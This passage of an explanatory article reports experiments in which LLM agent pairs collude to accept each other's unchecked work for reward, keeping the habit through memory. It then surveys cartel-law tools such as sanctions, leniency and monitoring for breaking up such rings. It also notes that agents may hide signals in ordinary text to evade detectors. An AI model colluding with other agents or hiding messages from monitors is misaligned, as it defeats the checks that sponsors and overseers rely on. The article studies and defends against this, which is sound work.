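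Replacing one agent broke up the pair only when the reward had also stopped. The newcomer then rejected unchecked work every time, but the remaining agent still accepted such work in 73% of verdicts for GPT-6-Luna, 99% for DeepSeek and 56% for Gemini. Telling the remaining GPT-6-Luna agent that it had a new partner made no difference. While the reward continued, newcomers also learned to collude. Pairs reached two joint acceptances within five episodes in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs and 13 of 15 Gemini runs, well above the rates for entirely new pairs. DeepSeek pairs colluded every time, whether one or both agents were new.

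The agents kept colluding because of their memory. Wiping all of it ended the collusion, but deleting only one part usually did not. With the past chat removed and the reward stopped, collusion ended for GPT-6-Luna, fell to 45% for Gemini and stayed at 100% for DeepSeek. Deleting the agents' private reflections had little effect on any model.

Cahyono also removed the original problem by telling the agents that complete logs would now fit through the channel. He then planted faulty work. Agents that had been colluding accepted it in two of 135 cases, and agents with wiped memories never did.

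These results come from one game with an impossible rule, in which no outsider lost money, and Cahyono grants that accepting a summary was a reasonable way to adapt to the rule. He also studied only pairs that had started colluding within ten episodes, which may make the habit look more persistent than it is. Still, a sponsor that breaks up a ring shouldn't assume the members will go back to honest voting. The sponsor usually can't wipe the memory of agents that other people run, and an agent that returns under a new name may keep its old habits.

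### Borrowing from cartel law

Competition authorities have dealt with the same problems among firms for decades. Idowu and colleagues sort the authorities' tools into sanctions, leniency, monitoring, market design and governance, and propose versions for AI agents. Their paper surveys possible measures and includes few tests on language-model agents.

Sanctions carry over most directly. A sponsor can fine an agent, take away its message channel or access to shared memory, move it to a low-value part of the pool, suspend it or ban it. In one study that Idowu and colleagues cite, pricing programs learned to collude less as the penalty rose, and almost stopped colluding when it was large. Those programs learned directly from the penalty, whereas Cahyono's agents often ignored theirs. Sanctions also fail when the sponsor cannot tell which agent or owner caused the collusion.

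Under a leniency policy, the first cartel member to confess escapes the fine. When the European Commission fined truck makers €2.93 billion in 2016, MAN avoided about €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel. The policy makes every member worry that a partner will confess first. If each of a member's nine partners has a 1% chance of confessing in any week, the weekly chance of discovery rises from 5% to about 13%, and the fine needed to deter membership falls from 180 units to about 68.

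If one owner controls every account in a ring, there is no independent member to confess. Agents that fell into the habit of returning votes may not know they have anything to report. Others may falsely report a ring to harm a rival, or take turns colluding and confessing if the sponsor pays for confessions. As with bounties for flags, the sponsor can make staged confessions unprofitable by paying only from fines collected from the other members.

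The risk of retaliation may also deter an agent from confessing. One proposal for programs that set prices would guarantee the revenue of the first program to leave a cartel if the others try to punish it. A pool could similarly guarantee a confessing agent its normal income for some weeks if its former partners flag its posts.

Agents should be easier to monitor than firms, because a platform can log every message, vote and use of memory. If a sponsor can run copies of the agents, it can replay a suspicious week with the message channel closed and see whether the group still votes together. It should also audit some agents at random, so that a ring cannot avoid detection by learning what triggers the detector. But agents may hide signals in ordinary text, and their owners can exchange instructions through channels the platform does not log.

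Market design covers the voting and payout rules, including how much participants can see. Idowu and colleagues suggest regularly changing agents' visible names so that the agents cannot form stable partnerships. The sponsor can still maintain persistent identities by keeping a private, permanent record of which agent used each name.

Governance tools apply to the people behind the agents. In some countries, firms bidding for public contracts must sign a statement that they prepared their bids independently. A pool's sponsor could similarly ask each owner to declare its other accounts and any arrangement to trade votes. A false declaration would give the sponsor grounds to act against the owner without proving what an agent intended, though requiring declarations would not prevent rings. Idowu and colleagues also advise denying the people who operate the agents access to the detector's settings.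 This matters most when the sponsor enters its own agents.
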